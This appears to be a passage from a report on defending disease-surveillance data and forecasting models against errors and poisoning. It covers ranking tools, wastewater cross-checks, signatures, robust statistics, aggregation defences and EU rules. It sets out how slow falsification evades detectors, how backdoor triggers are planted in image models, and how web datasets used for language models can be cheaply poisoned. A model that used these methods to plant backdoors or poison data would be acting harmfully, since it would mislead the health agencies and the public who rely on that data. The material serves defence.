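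*Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed system that handles up to 5 million data points a day. A reviewer opens a highly ranked point and sees a map and a graph, and can add curves for neighbouring counties, the state or the country to the graph. The reviewer records what kind of event it was, how serious it was, and whether the highlighted point was its source. Reviewers can also join several events into one finding. One reviewer noticed that several parts of Puerto Rico had repeated sudden rises in respiratory illness in the same month.

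People have to make these judgements because the top of the list mixes outbreaks with faulty data. In about 14% of events, the program highlighted a point near the real problem. Automatically deleting the highlighted value in those cases would have removed the wrong number.

The group evaluated the system for three months, first adding filters, then maps of where unusual values were concentrated, then a display of how scores changed as agencies revised their data. It compared the results with two earlier periods, 120 weeks when reviewers searched a dashboard by hand and over 30 weeks when they used only a ranked list. With the full system, reviewers recorded events 54 times faster than by hand and 5 times faster than with the list alone.

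The 54-fold gain is relative to a period of manual searching, after reviewers had abandoned traditional alerts, although the paper's abstract presents it as an improvement over those alerts. The fivefold gain is the part of the improvement that came after Delphi had a ranking. Some of it probably came from better forms, since one reviewer recalled spending a good deal of time on scrolling, sorting and documenting.

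Only three people reviewed the data, and reviewers had helped design the system. Because the periods followed one another, practice and changes in the data could also have affected the reviewers' speed. The main measure was the number of events they recorded per minute, which would rise if they recorded more trivial ones. Joshi and colleagues point out that nobody later corrected a recorded event and that the combined findings matched notable public health events when staff rechecked them. This is reassuring about the recorded events.

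It reveals little about the events the reviewers missed. Joshi and colleagues believe that the reviewers missed far more events than they misjudged, but nobody has a complete list of the faults and outbreaks in the data. A reviewer who records 49 events in a session may have found most of the events or only a tenth of them. In the earlier example with 50 faulty points, someone who inspects 25 points a day will miss at least half, even if the ranking is perfect.

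Despite this, the system is clearly useful. Joshi's summary of her doctoral thesis, *Data Monitoring for Large Scale Public Health Data* (2025), reports that reviewers found about 200 significant outbreaks, data problems or changes in disease behaviour among 15 million new data points a week. The evidence supports using ranking to direct reviewers' limited attention, but it does not yet give an error rate that an agency could rely on.

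### Checking one stream against another

Once a reviewer has found a strange value, other data can help to explain it. The table shows what they might expect to see.

| Explanation | Reported cases | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | Rise over several days and stay high | Virus in wastewater rises, often earlier, and hospital admissions follow |
| Backlog | Jump for a day or two after low counts | Wastewater and admissions stay the same, and many specimen dates are old |
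| Planted cases | Follow whatever pattern the attacker chose | Nothing changes unless the attacker altered those data too |
| Recovery | Fall gradually in many places | Wastewater and admissions also fall, at different times |
| Lost reports | Drop suddenly, often at one laboratory or hospital | Unaffected streams continue as before |

Surveillance staff in England made this comparison routinely. They scored each alarm for its size, whether it was a repeat, whether it went against the national trend, and whether several surveillance systems had raised it at the same time. Size and agreement between systems were most strongly linked to the final decision. Those links partly reflect the rules, since the scores fed into the decision, but they also show what experienced staff found persuasive.

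Sharon Greene of New York City's Bureau of Communicable Disease used a scan statistic, a method normally used to find clusters of illness, to find sudden drops in emergency department data instead. According to CDC's *NSSP Update* (2019), the method compares the number of visits with the number expected for the season and day of the week, and adjusts for the many comparisons it makes. If one hospital's visits fall by 90% overnight while neighbouring hospitals stay busy, the cause is much more likely to be a broken data connection than a sudden improvement in health.

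A program can also combine streams. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection*, built one called LRTrend and tested it on 12 streams of US COVID-19 data from 2021 and 2022, including hospital admissions, doctor visits, internet searches and Facebook surveys. It estimates how fast each stream is growing, calculates how surprising that growth is, and combines the results with Stouffer's method:

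*combined score = sum of the scores ÷ √(number of streams)*

Suppose four data streams are each one standard deviation above normal. Each would be that high by chance about 16% of the time, so none is alarming alone. Their combined score is 4 ÷ √4 = 2, which would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Combining streams improved detection by an average of 50% for the four weakest streams and 21% for five middling ones, but only 2% for the three best. LRTrend often detected regional waves within two weeks of their start.

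The same formula gives a combined score of 2 whether four streams are each at one standard deviation or one is at four and the other three are at zero. The first pattern looks like an outbreak and the second like a fault in one stream, so a reviewer needs to see the separate scores too. The standard formula also assumes that errors in one stream are independent of errors in the others. If one laboratory supplies the figures for both cases and the share of positive tests, a single mistake there can look like two pieces of evidence.

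The test was also somewhat generous. Lyu and colleagues used the three best streams to decide in hindsight when real waves had occurred, then tested how well the program found those waves. They accepted a false positive rate of 5%. If that rate applied to one day's check of all 305 regions in the data, the program would raise about 15 false alarms even when no disease was spreading.

Distance is a poor guide to which regions to check against each other. LRTrend's detection improved, often by 10% to 20%, when it averaged regions whose outbreaks had grown alike in the past, but got worse when it averaged regions linked by travel, commuting or distance. Neighbouring regions may also share a reporting fault. If a state health department's software fails, every county in the state may lose reports on the same day, so a drop in all of them would not show that cases had fallen.

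### The streams do not move together

Memon and colleagues point out that cases, admissions and deaths all trail infections by days to weeks. When an epidemic starts to grow or decline, accurate data streams will disagree for a while because some show the change later than others. Cross-checks are therefore least reliable when an agency most wants to know what is happening.

Wastewater is the most attractive independent check because infected people shed the virus whether or not they get a test. The people who handle the samples also usually don't handle hospital records. The table shows how many days the wastewater signal came before other signs of COVID-19 in several places. The figures for Greece and Canada come from studies that *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine* reviews. Those for Italy come from *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy*,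 and those for France come from *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2* (Liabeuf, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026).

| Place | Days before cases | Days before hospital admissions | Days before deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attica, Greece | 5 | 8 | Not given |
| Ottawa and Hamilton, before mass vaccination | 5–10 | 10–14 | 19–20 |
| Ottawa and Hamilton, after mass vaccination | 0 | 3–4 | 9–18 |
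| Veneto, Italy | 5.2 | 4.25 | Not given |
| Montpellier, France, during the pandemic | Varied by wave | 8–12 | Up to 30 |

If cases triple today, a reviewer can check last week's wastewater immediately but may have to wait a week or more for admissions to confirm that the rise is real. A rule based on these delays can become outdated. In the Canadian figures, the warning came 10 to 14 days before admissions until vaccination shortened the gap to 3 or 4 days. A reviewer who still expected the longer gap would have distrusted a real rise.

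Wastewater's lead also depends on how people test. *Estimating the COVID-19 prevalence from wastewater* found that wastewater was probably less than a week ahead of infections among people who tested regularly, and concluded that it had no significant advantage over rapid tests for spotting a new wave. *Methodic aspects of influenza and respiratory syncytial virus detection in raw wastewater* describes inconsistent results for influenza and RSV, including one study in which wastewater was about a week behind ordinary influenza surveillance.

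Liabeuf and colleagues had an unusually long wastewater record, with 345 samples over more than five years, and compared it with 15 health indicators. Wastewater usually led these indicators, but it lagged behind them in 13.5% of the statistically significant comparisons. The researchers sampled only once or twice a week and calculated values for the days between, so a lead given in days is less exact than it looks.

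The paper's results section describes a high peak in positive tests in July 2025 with no matching rise in the wastewater data. Its discussion section describes a peak in the wastewater data with no matching rise in cases, and suggests that too few people were being tested during the summer holidays. The two accounts can't both be right, and too little testing would not explain a peak in positive tests. A disagreement between data streams is a good reason to investigate, but someone still has to find out which stream is wrong, if either is.

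### A slow change in every stream

These methods look for the sudden jumps and drops that honest mistakes tend to cause, such as the false spikes that forecasters copied into their predictions. They would probably also expose a crude attack. If an intruder added 200 cases in one day to a county that normally reports 100, the county would appear near the top of Delphi's list, and a reviewer would see that its wastewater readings and hospital admissions had not changed.

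An attacker could avoid detection by keeping each day's change small. The 2024 ranking method predicts each count from the counts on the nearest days. For the newest count, yesterday's count gets about 39% of the weight, and the past week's counts together get 97%. Suppose a county has 100 cases a day and an attacker deletes slightly more of them each day, so that the reported count falls by 1% a day. Each prediction will be about 2.6% higher than the reported count, a gap of two or three cases. Random variation normally moves the count by about 10 cases, so the gap would not stand out. After 30 days, the attacker is hiding 26% of the cases.

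Hiding growth could be even easier. If real cases rise by 1% a day from 100 and the intruder removes enough to keep the reported count at 100, the prediction matches the reported count. After 30 days, the county has about 135 real cases a day.

Joshi and colleagues noticed a related weakness during deployment, with no attacker involved. The method's scores did not match the experts' judgement at turning points or in trends lasting longer than a week. They kept it because it was much quicker to run than a more accurate method. FlaSH has a similar limitation. It retrains at least every three months on the stream's own history, so a small false change can become part of what it treats as normal.

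Other data streams could still expose the deletions unless the attacker also lowered admissions and deaths by plausible amounts and with plausible delays. Even if the attacker had broken into a central database that holds all those streams, wastewater results held by another organisation could reveal the tampering.

The attacker would not need to get the delays exactly right. The gap between wastewater and admissions can be 3 days or 14, so a reviewer has to accept a wide range of patterns as normal. Virus levels also drift. In Montpellier, the typical amount in wastewater fell more than tenfold over the study, probably because of immunity, new variants and fewer infections. An agency that investigated every slow change in the relationship between its data streams would be investigating constantly, so it has to tolerate some drift, and an attacker could hide false data within that tolerance.

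Nobody has measured how much falsification could escape reviewers. Delphi evaluated its tools on real data streams, which makes the results more relevant to daily work, but it did not plant deliberate falsifications to see whether reviewers would notice. Researchers could test this fairly simply by taking a private copy of past data, gradually lowering the counts in one stream, then in several, and recording how many cases they could hide before a reviewer objected.

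They could also test the reverse tactic, in which an attacker creates many obvious errors to hide a subtle one. If reviewers inspect 25 points a day, 25 planted spikes could fill the list and keep them from reaching a real outbreak. Reviewers could use Delphi's filters to exclude the source of the spikes, but that would also remove any real outbreak in that source from the list.

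## Which defences limit the harm of bad data?

Delphi's ranked lists help reviewers find sudden faults but are of little use against false data that change slowly. An agency also needs defences that work when nobody has spotted the bad figure. It can make records harder to forge and train its models so that a few false records have little influence. Some false data will still get through, so the agency also needs a way to keep working and repair the damage.

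### Records with a checkable origin

Authenticated submission prevents a stranger from sending test results in a laboratory's name. When a laboratory reports positive measles tests to a state health department, for example, the department's system accepts the file only if the sender proves its identity, usually with a secret key stored on the laboratory's computer.

A digital signature lets the department detect changes made to a file after it arrives. The laboratory's software uses a secret key to calculate a code from the file's contents, and the department can check at any time that the two still match. If an intruder changes a positive test to negative in the department's database, the code will no longer match the contents.

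Signing individual records doesn't reveal whether others are missing, so the laboratory should also sign the number of records it sent. Even an unsigned count would have helped England in 2020. A program comparing the case count in each laboratory's list with the count in the Excel template would have exposed the missing cases as soon as a list exceeded the template's row limit.

A provenance log records who changed each figure, when and why. A versioned database, such as Delphi's public archive of COVID-19 indicators, saves each correction as a new version and keeps the old one. If staff discover that somebody has been falsifying counts since March, they can roll back to the February version.

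| Defence | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated submission | An outsider who sends results in a laboratory's name | Anyone with a stolen key or account |
| Signed records | Unnoticed changes after the laboratory has signed | False results that the laboratory itself signed |
| Signed record counts | Unnoticed loss or deletion of records | Cases that nobody tested or reported |
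| Provenance log | Untraceable edits by people with valid accounts | Edits with a plausible reason, or by someone who can also alter the log |
| Versioned data | Permanent loss of the correct figures | Errors that were there from the first version |

None of these defences stops a false report from a legitimate source. If a laboratory reports infected people as negative, its signature proves only that the wrong results came from that laboratory. The same is true of a hospital that withholds cases or a government that smooths its death counts. A valid signature might even make people trust a false figure more. Authentication would not necessarily have stopped the attackers who deleted Brazil's COVID-19 data either, since they used valid credentials. A versioned copy that they could not access would have been more useful.

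Hershkovitz recommends provenance controls when a dataset is first created, not only when a model goes into use. If an agency waits and signs five years of old counts today, it can later prove only that nobody has changed them since it signed them.

### Medians, and the outbreaks they hide

When a false record reaches a model, its effect depends partly on how the model combines reports. Suppose five hospitals report 10, 11, 12, 13 and 200 cases. The mean is 49.2, which is far from every report. The median, the middle value when the counts are in order, is 12. If the 200 is a typing error, using the median keeps it from distorting the result, which would still be 12 if the hospital had entered 2,000.

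But if the 200 is correct, one hospital is treating a large local outbreak, and using the median hides it. An agency that multiplied the median by five would estimate 60 cases instead of 246. The five numbers are the same whether or not the 200 is correct, so no formula that uses only these numbers can settle the question, and somebody has to phone the hospital to find out.

An agency can avoid part of this problem by setting the baseline with the median and still comparing every new count with that baseline. In the eight-week alarm from the first section, a count of 40 instead of 12 raised the threshold so far that the alarm missed an outbreak of 30 cases. Suppose the alarm instead used the median count and measured the spread by the median distance from it, multiplied by 1.48 for comparability with a standard deviation. The threshold would be about 14 whether the last count was 12 or 40,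 and the outbreak of 30 would set off the alarm.

A median resists false values only while they are in the minority. An attacker who makes two of the five hospitals report zero can lower the median no further than 10, but one who controls three hospitals' reports can set it to any value. The median also follows a slow drift in the data. If false counts in the eight-week alarm climb by one case a week from 10 to 17, the threshold ends up at about 19, although one of those counts might set off the alarm before then. *Manipulating Machine Learning* cites research on such "boiling frog" attacks, which contaminate a regularly retrained detector a little at a time.

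### Fitting a trend without the worst points

Forecasting models often fit a trend, for which a median of the counts is not enough. Trimmed regression fits the trend while leaving out the records that match it worst. The version in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, called TRIM, has four steps:

1. Assume a number of false records, and fit the model to a random selection that leaves out that many.
2. Measure how far every record, including those left out, lies from the model's prediction.
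3. Keep the records that lie closest, again leaving out the assumed number, and fit the model to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving.

The researchers tested TRIM on warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices, with false records equal to 4% to 20% of the genuine ones. In one of the house-price tests, poisoning multiplied an undefended model's mean squared error by about 60. With TRIM, the error stayed within 1% of the error on clean data, and the calculation took a fraction of a second.

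Older methods did much worse in the same tests. In one case, Huber regression, which gives less weight to points far from the fitted line, made the error more than three times as large as it was with no defence. But Huber regression did well in tests by Müller and colleagues. When they added 2% of false records to the warfarin data, the average dose error rose by 29% for a typical model but by less than 1% for Huber regression. The difference is probably due to the attacks. Müller and colleagues used false records with extreme doses, which Huber regression is designed to discount, while the other team placed false records close to the genuine ones. A defence's results against one attack are therefore a poor guide to its results against another. Neither team designed its attack to get past trimming.

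The 2% figure is realistic for shared data. The warfarin dataset's 59 contributors supplied an average of 1.7% each, so one dishonest contributor could have done this much damage. In a national dataset built from 50 states, the average state would supply 2%.

TRIM's main practical weakness is that the user must specify how many records are false. Too low a number leaves some poison in the data, and too high a number removes genuine records. To address this, Müller and colleagues tried several numbers and stopped when further deletions no longer reduced the error sharply. Their version brought the typical error in the warfarin test back to almost exactly its original level, and took an average of 1.6 minutes per dataset. It relies on the error dropping suddenly once the last extreme record is removed, so it may have more trouble with false records that resemble genuine ones.

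Trimming is also risky with a short series. In the earlier county, with counts of 100, 120 and 144 and a false 120 in the fourth week, an ordinary fit gives weekly growth of 7.6% instead of 20%. If TRIM is set to discard one of the four counts, it can start from any of four selections of three weeks. One leads to the correct 20%, two lead to about 5%, and one leads to no growth. The three runs with wrong results discard a correct count and keep the false one, so they do worse than no defence. Running all four and choosing the closest fit solves the problem here, but *Manipulating Machine Learning* acknowledges that no efficient method guarantees the best selection in a large dataset.

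Even the best choice of which counts to trim can't show whether the discarded count was wrong. If cases really had fallen to 120 because the epidemic had peaked, trimming would delete the first evidence of the peak.

### When hospitals train a model together

Hospitals that can't pool their patient records can still train a shared model through federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends the resulting changes in the model's internal numbers to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the changes, updates the shared model and sends it back for another round. Because the records never leave the hospitals, the coordinator can't inspect them for errors. A dishonest hospital can also send false changes without falsifying any records.

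The usual defence is robust aggregation, in which the coordinator replaces the average with a calculation less affected by extreme values, such as the median. If five hospitals propose raising one of the model's numbers by 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 2.00, the coordinator raises it by the median, 0.12, instead of the average, 0.49.

An attacker who knows the rule can choose false values that look normal. Suppose five hospitals would honestly have proposed 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14. If the last hospital sends 0.10 instead of 0.14, the median falls from 0.12 to 0.11, and the false value does not look unusual. Small changes like this can add up over many rounds, although the honest hospitals' later updates will correct some of the damage. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the security research in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*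 and concluded that robust aggregation is inadequate against sophisticated attackers, who keep their changes within the normal range.

Robust aggregation can also discount an honest hospital with unusual patients. The first hospital to treat a new disease might send changes unlike any other hospital's, and the coordinator would largely ignore them until others saw similar cases.

### Voting among separate models

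A stronger defence limits how many models a false record can reach. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and takes a majority vote. Suppose an agency has 51 such models, and 38 of them classify this week's data as an outbreak while 13 do not. An attacker who adds or deletes 12 training records can affect at most 12 models. Even if all 12 change their output, the vote is still 26 to 25 for an outbreak, whichever records the attacker chooses.

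Altering a record can do more damage than adding or deleting one. Levine and Feizi use a record's contents to decide which model receives it, so an altered record may move from one model's data to another's and change two votes. The guarantee then covers only six altered records, or 12 if each record is assigned by a fixed identifier that the attacker can't change.

An agency could extend the idea by assigning all of a hospital's records to the same model. A dishonest hospital could then change only one vote, even if it falsified every record, so the result would stay the same even if 12 hospitals were dishonest. This would work only with authenticated submission, because an intruder who could send records in any hospital's name could send false records to every model.

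The drawback is that each model learns from only a small part of the data. With 50 models and a set of 50,000 small photographs, Levine and Feizi's method classified 70% of test images correctly. For half of the test images, the answer was correct and adding or deleting nine records could not change it. More models don't always give more protection. On photographs of traffic signs, going from 50 models to 100 cut accuracy from 89% to 56% and the guarantee for half of the images from 20 records to four, because the individual models had become so poor.

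Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured the drawbacks of aggregation defences on a harder task, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. They also planted a backdoor with a black square as the trigger. The table shows some of their results.

| Number of models | Correct answers | Time to classify 50,000 images | Backdoor success with 32 poisoned images | Backdoor success with 384 poisoned images |
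|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 15 seconds | 70% | 98% |
| 3 | 35.9% | 29 seconds | 54% | 98% |
| 16 | 18.3% | 119 seconds | 23% | 97% |

Voting among 16 models greatly reduced the success of the smallest attack but also lowered accuracy by about two thirds. It made almost no difference against 384 poisoned images, which were only 0.03% of the training data. Voting worked much better when the trigger was a single pixel, where 16 models reduced the success rate of an attack with 3,843 poisoned images from 81% to 2%. Wang and Feizi explain that a model needs a certain number of poisoned examples to learn a trigger, and splitting the data gives each model fewer of them. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

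The loss of accuracy should be smaller on easier tasks, such as choosing between "outbreak" and "no outbreak" instead of among 1,000 categories. But surveillance datasets are often small. Five years of weekly counts from one county would give each of 51 models about five weeks of data, too little to learn a seasonal pattern. With data from 3,000 counties, each model could have the full history of about 59 counties. Wang and Feizi suggest choosing the number of models by dividing the available data by the amount that one accurate model needs.

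Wang and Feizi also describe a variant called Temporal Aggregation, in which each model learns from data from a different period. It protects against an attacker who starts too late or stops too soon to affect most of the periods. It would help a health agency if an intruder had access to its database for six weeks, but not if strategic misreporting had gone on for years.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives each part of the data to several models in an overlapping pattern, which allows stronger guarantees than giving each model a completely separate part. There may be limited room for further progress. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting is already close to the best possible defence if the individual models learn as much as possible from little data, though this is a conjecture.

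Another approach keeps the ordinary training method and calculates how much poisoning the resulting model could withstand. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents the first general method that does this exactly, under stated assumptions about the attack. It certifies a model if, and only if, no attack within those assumptions could succeed. Exact calculations can become very slow as datasets grow. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that even for linear classifiers, among the simplest models, finding how much poisoning would change one prediction is NP-complete. No known method solves every large problem of that type quickly, so the paper calculates upper and lower limits on the amount instead.

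### False data at run time

Robust training doesn't protect a model from false data that arrive later. If somebody falsifies this week's count, all 51 models receive the same false figure, and they may all vote the same way.

Liu and colleagues tested three defences against this kind of input manipulation in forecasts of traffic and electricity use. One trains the model against a second program that keeps looking for the most harmful changes to the model's input. The other two add random noise to the data so that the model depends less on exact values.

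On traffic data, when all eight other series were altered, training against simulated attacks cut the forecast loss from 0.46 to 0.20, slightly below the undefended model's loss without an attack. On electricity data, the results depended on the attack. When an attack that chose its changes partly at random altered one other series, all three defences made the forecast worse, raising the loss from 0.44 to 0.49 with training against simulated attacks and to 0.59 with either kind of noise. When the same attack altered five series, training against simulated attacks reduced the loss from 0.91 to 0.53. An agency would therefore need to test a defence on its own data, against several attacks, before relying on it.

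### A framework with four layers

Hershkovitz concludes that no single defence can reliably prevent poisoning. Abtahi and colleagues agree and propose four layers of defence for healthcare AI. The monitoring layer checks for signs of poisoning, and the active defence layer limits its effect with methods such as robust aggregation. The governance layer includes compulsory testing, gradual introduction of new models and an incident plan. The design layer reduces opportunities for attack, for instance through supplier checks and models constrained by known medical rules.

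Abtahi and colleagues' main proposal for monitoring is MEDLEY, a system that runs several different models on the same cases and records where they disagree. Some disagreement is normal, and they note that even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. MEDLEY would learn each institution's usual level of disagreement and alert staff if it suddenly rose, especially for one group of patients. Staff would then decide whether the cause was poisoning, a real medical change or an improvement in one of the models.

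Abtahi and colleagues ran no experiments. The table lists the evidence they took from other research separately from the conclusions they reached by analysis.

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| As few as 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise a model | Laboratory experiments by other teams |
| Eight ways to attack healthcare AI | Hypothetical scenarios |
| Poisoning commonly stays hidden for 6 to 12 months | The researchers' estimate |
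| The best defence for each scenario | Analysis, without a test |
| MEDLEY can reveal poisoning | Theoretical proposal, without a test |

The framework is most useful as a checklist, and its defences need testing. Abtahi and colleagues recommend robust aggregation as the main protection for a model that several hospitals train together, even though they found it inadequate against sophisticated attackers. They also don't know how many false alarms MEDLEY would raise or how much it would cost to run.

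None of the eight scenarios concerns outbreak detection. MEDLEY would have the same weakness there as an ensemble, because its models may not disagree if they all use the same false counts. Comparing a newly retrained model with last month's version might reveal a sudden change, but a new variant of the pathogen would also cause one.

The idea of building known limits into a model is easier to apply to surveillance. Abtahi and colleagues describe a dental program that converts video of a smile into 13 points on the face and eight measurements, which makes an anatomically impossible result easy to see. A mechanistic epidemic model allows a similar check. If the model fits false counts by estimating that people with influenza stay infectious for three months, an epidemiologist will know something is wrong. But a plausible estimate would pass even if it came from false data.

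### Carrying on and repairing the damage

Hershkovitz advises organisations to assume that some poisoning will occur and to decide beforehand how they will work when they no longer trust their data. A health agency could keep a fallback model that uses few data streams, preferably from organisations that don't supply the main model. The fallback need not be sophisticated, since even a simple projection would have been more accurate than Google Flu Trends, and South Korea's improvised hotline and forms captured most cases during its outage. If the agency runs the fallback every week, staff will know its usual errors before they need it, and a sudden gap between the two models' estimates can serve as a warning.

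A person should approve any step that could hide an outbreak or spread an error, such as deleting an extreme count, changing past figures or putting a retrained model into use. In the five-hospital example, somebody would call the hospital with 200 cases before a program removed its report. Approval adds little if the reviewer sees only the data that misled the model. An agency could require two people to approve changes to past counts, so that one dishonest employee or one stolen account would not be enough to alter them. Hershkovitz also recommends exercises that test how analysts behave when an AI system's output is plausible but unreliable.

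Suppose that on 12 April, staff discover that an intruder has been lowering case counts since 1 March. They close the intruder's account and save a copy of the corrupted database for investigators. Then they roll the database back to 28 February. This removes the false edits but also six weeks of genuine reports, which staff have to reload from the laboratories' signed files. Without those files, they would have to ask each laboratory to send its results again.

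An intruder may have made changes before 28 February that nobody has found, and these will remain if staff go back only to that date. With a complete set of signed files, staff can go back much further and lose only time.

The model also needs repair. If the agency retrains it every week, about six versions have been trained on false counts. Staff should train a new model on the repaired data, because updating the latest version could preserve the effects of those counts. They can then rerun the forecasts made since 1 March and correct any that officials might still be using.

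Most forecasting models are small enough to retrain quickly, but a health agency usually can't retrain a large language model that it bought or downloaded. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) gives a mathematical framework for both poisoning and unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular records from a trained model. Hershkovitz describes unlearning and other repairs to trained models as immature and costly. For now, replacing a poisoned model with one from another source is probably safer than trying to repair it, as long as the replacement wasn't built on the same poisoned base model.

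Other organisations may still hold the false figures after the agency has corrected its own, as happened with the misclassified gut bacterium. If the agency logs who downloads each version of its data, it can at least warn them.

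## What do laws and official guidance require?

Health agencies usually aren't legally required to sign their records or run a fallback model. The European Union has a binding law that names data poisoning, but it probably doesn't cover most outbreak surveillance. US and allied cybersecurity agencies have published detailed advice on protecting AI data, and NIST has published a taxonomy of attacks, but following either is voluntary. Governments have a treaty duty to answer when WHO asks about a suspected outbreak. Privacy laws restrict how hospitals and agencies can search patient records for signs of tampering.

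### The EU's rule on data poisoning

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets strict requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* covers accidents and attacks separately. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and backup plans are one way to do this. They must also withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and input manipulation.

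Strategic misreporting fits neither duty well. A hospital that withholds cases has permission to send data, so it isn't obviously an unauthorised third party. Its false count isn't an accidental fault either. A court might still apply the duty on errors, because that duty also covers problems that arise when a system interacts with people.

Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a model might predict many cases in one city, leading officials to send extra tests there. The officials then find more cases, and the next version of the model learns from case counts that are higher partly because of the extra testing.

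Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires measures against data poisoning, but it doesn't prescribe a test or say how many false records a model must withstand. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. Abtahi and colleagues criticize the Act for not specifically requiring adversarial testing of medical devices that use AI.

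Technical standards are meant to supply the detail, and the law presumes that a system complies if it follows them. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

The EU postponed the rules partly because the standards are missing, so Article 15 does not bind anyone yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for the Act's list of high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

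### Is outbreak surveillance high-risk?

A system can be high-risk if it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment. Some programs that diagnose individual patients qualify as medical devices, but a program that counts diagnoses across a region normally would not.

Otherwise, a system is high-risk only if its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this list as exhaustive. The list covers eight areas, including education, policing and border control, and has no entry for disease surveillance. The closest entries concern access to healthcare, emergency calls, dispatch of emergency services and triage of emergency patients.

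Under the draft, a forecasting system belongs in the emergency category only if its purpose is to decide when or where to send emergency services. The draft excludes general disaster forecasting, such as modelling how a wildfire might spread or scanning social media for new topics. ECDC's episomer does something close to this social media scanning, although the draft's examples concern disasters rather than epidemics.

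The table applies the same reasoning to some invented tools.

| What the tool does | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts influenza admissions by region | No | It doesn't direct emergency services |
| Looks for unusual numbers of posts about fever | No | It resembles the Commission's social media example |
| Tells an ambulance service where to send crews during an epidemic | Yes | It directs emergency services |
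| Maps likely demand for ambulances, which managers review before they position crews | No, through an exemption | It only prepares a decision that people make |
| Decides which patients qualify for a scarce treatment at a public hospital | Yes | It determines access to healthcare |

To claim the exemption, the developer must show, for example, that the system's task is narrow or preparatory. Human review alone isn't enough, and a system that profiles individuals can't be exempt.

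Article 15 could therefore exclude a national forecast that misleads hundreds of hospitals but apply to a tool that uses the forecast to send out ten ambulances. If a developer combines the two, the Commission may treat them as one high-risk system, which would give the developer a legal reason to protect the case counts used in the forecast.

This classification could still change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to finalize them by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

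### What cybersecurity agencies advise

*AI Data Security* (2025) is the most detailed official advice on the subject. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review that advice. A health agency could make parts of it binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract.

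| Stage | What the guidance asks for |
|---|---|
| Receiving data | Check for false or inaccurate material, then sign the dataset |
| Storing data | Record every change in a log that nobody can rewrite, with each revision signed by the person who made it |
| Before training | Check the database's certificate, and stop and audit the whole database if it fails |
| Using another organisation's model | Ask the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material |
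| Running the model | Monitor inputs and outputs, and protect user feedback as carefully as training data |

The guidance also explains how attackers can cheaply poison data collected from the web. Some large datasets are lists of links to images or text, and anyone who buys an expired web address on the list can replace its content. Buying enough addresses for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and for one dataset as little as $60. Wikipedia releases copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, leaving editors no time to correct it. One analysis estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A health agency is most likely to be exposed to such text through a language model it buys.

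The guidance recommends that users detect replaced files by comparing each download with a digital fingerprint of the original and discarding anything that doesn't match. Case counts need a more flexible rule because backfill changes them every week. An agency that discarded every changed file would reject corrections along with tampered counts. Signed revisions solve this problem because the agency can accept a new count if it knows who changed it.

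Some of the advice suits outbreak data poorly. According to the guidance, gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones an attack. In disease surveillance, an abrupt jump often comes from a backlog or a real outbreak. An attacker who lowers the reported count by 1% a day, as in the earlier example, would produce the gradual change that the guidance associates with drift.

The guidance also recommends removing suspicious values before training, which could delete the outbreak data that a model most needs to learn from. For web data, it suggests trusting material that appears on many sites. This makes an attack harder, but it would delay the first local report of an outbreak and could favour a rumour that many sites had copied.

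The physicians Terry Adirim and Amy Molten write in a 2026 commentary that US public health agencies are adopting many AI tools under fragmented regulation and validation standards, according to CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems*.

### When WHO asks a government to verify a report

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that covers nearly every country, provide a way to check official information against other sources, though they don't mention poisoned models. Article 9 lets WHO use reports that don't come from the government concerned, such as news stories or messages from doctors. Systems like EIOS help WHO find these reports.

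WHO assesses the report and asks the government to verify it. Under Article 10, the government must acknowledge the request and provide the available information about the event within 24 hours. Other governments must also tell WHO about evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveller, within 24 hours if practicable.

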